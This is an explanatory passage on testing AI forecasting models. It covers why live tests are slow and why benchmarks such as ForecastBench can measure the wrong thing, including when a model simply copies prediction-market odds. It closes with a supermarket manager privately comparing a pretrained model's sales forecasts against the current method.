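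A live test takes a year to cover a full set of seasons, and by then newer models are usually available. Even an uncontaminated live test can measure the wrong thing. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues tabulated, 3,220 came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) mentions questions about the ratings of chess players. A model that can look up the current odds on a prediction market can match the human crowd by copying those odds. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market's odds and scoring how much it improves on them.

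The supermarket's manager can run a private live test fairly easily. Each evening, the pretrained model and the current method forecast the next 28 days from the same sales data. The manager saves both forecasts with a timestamp and orders stock using the current method's forecast. After a few months, the saved forecasts would give a clean comparison for those months, though not yet for Christmas.
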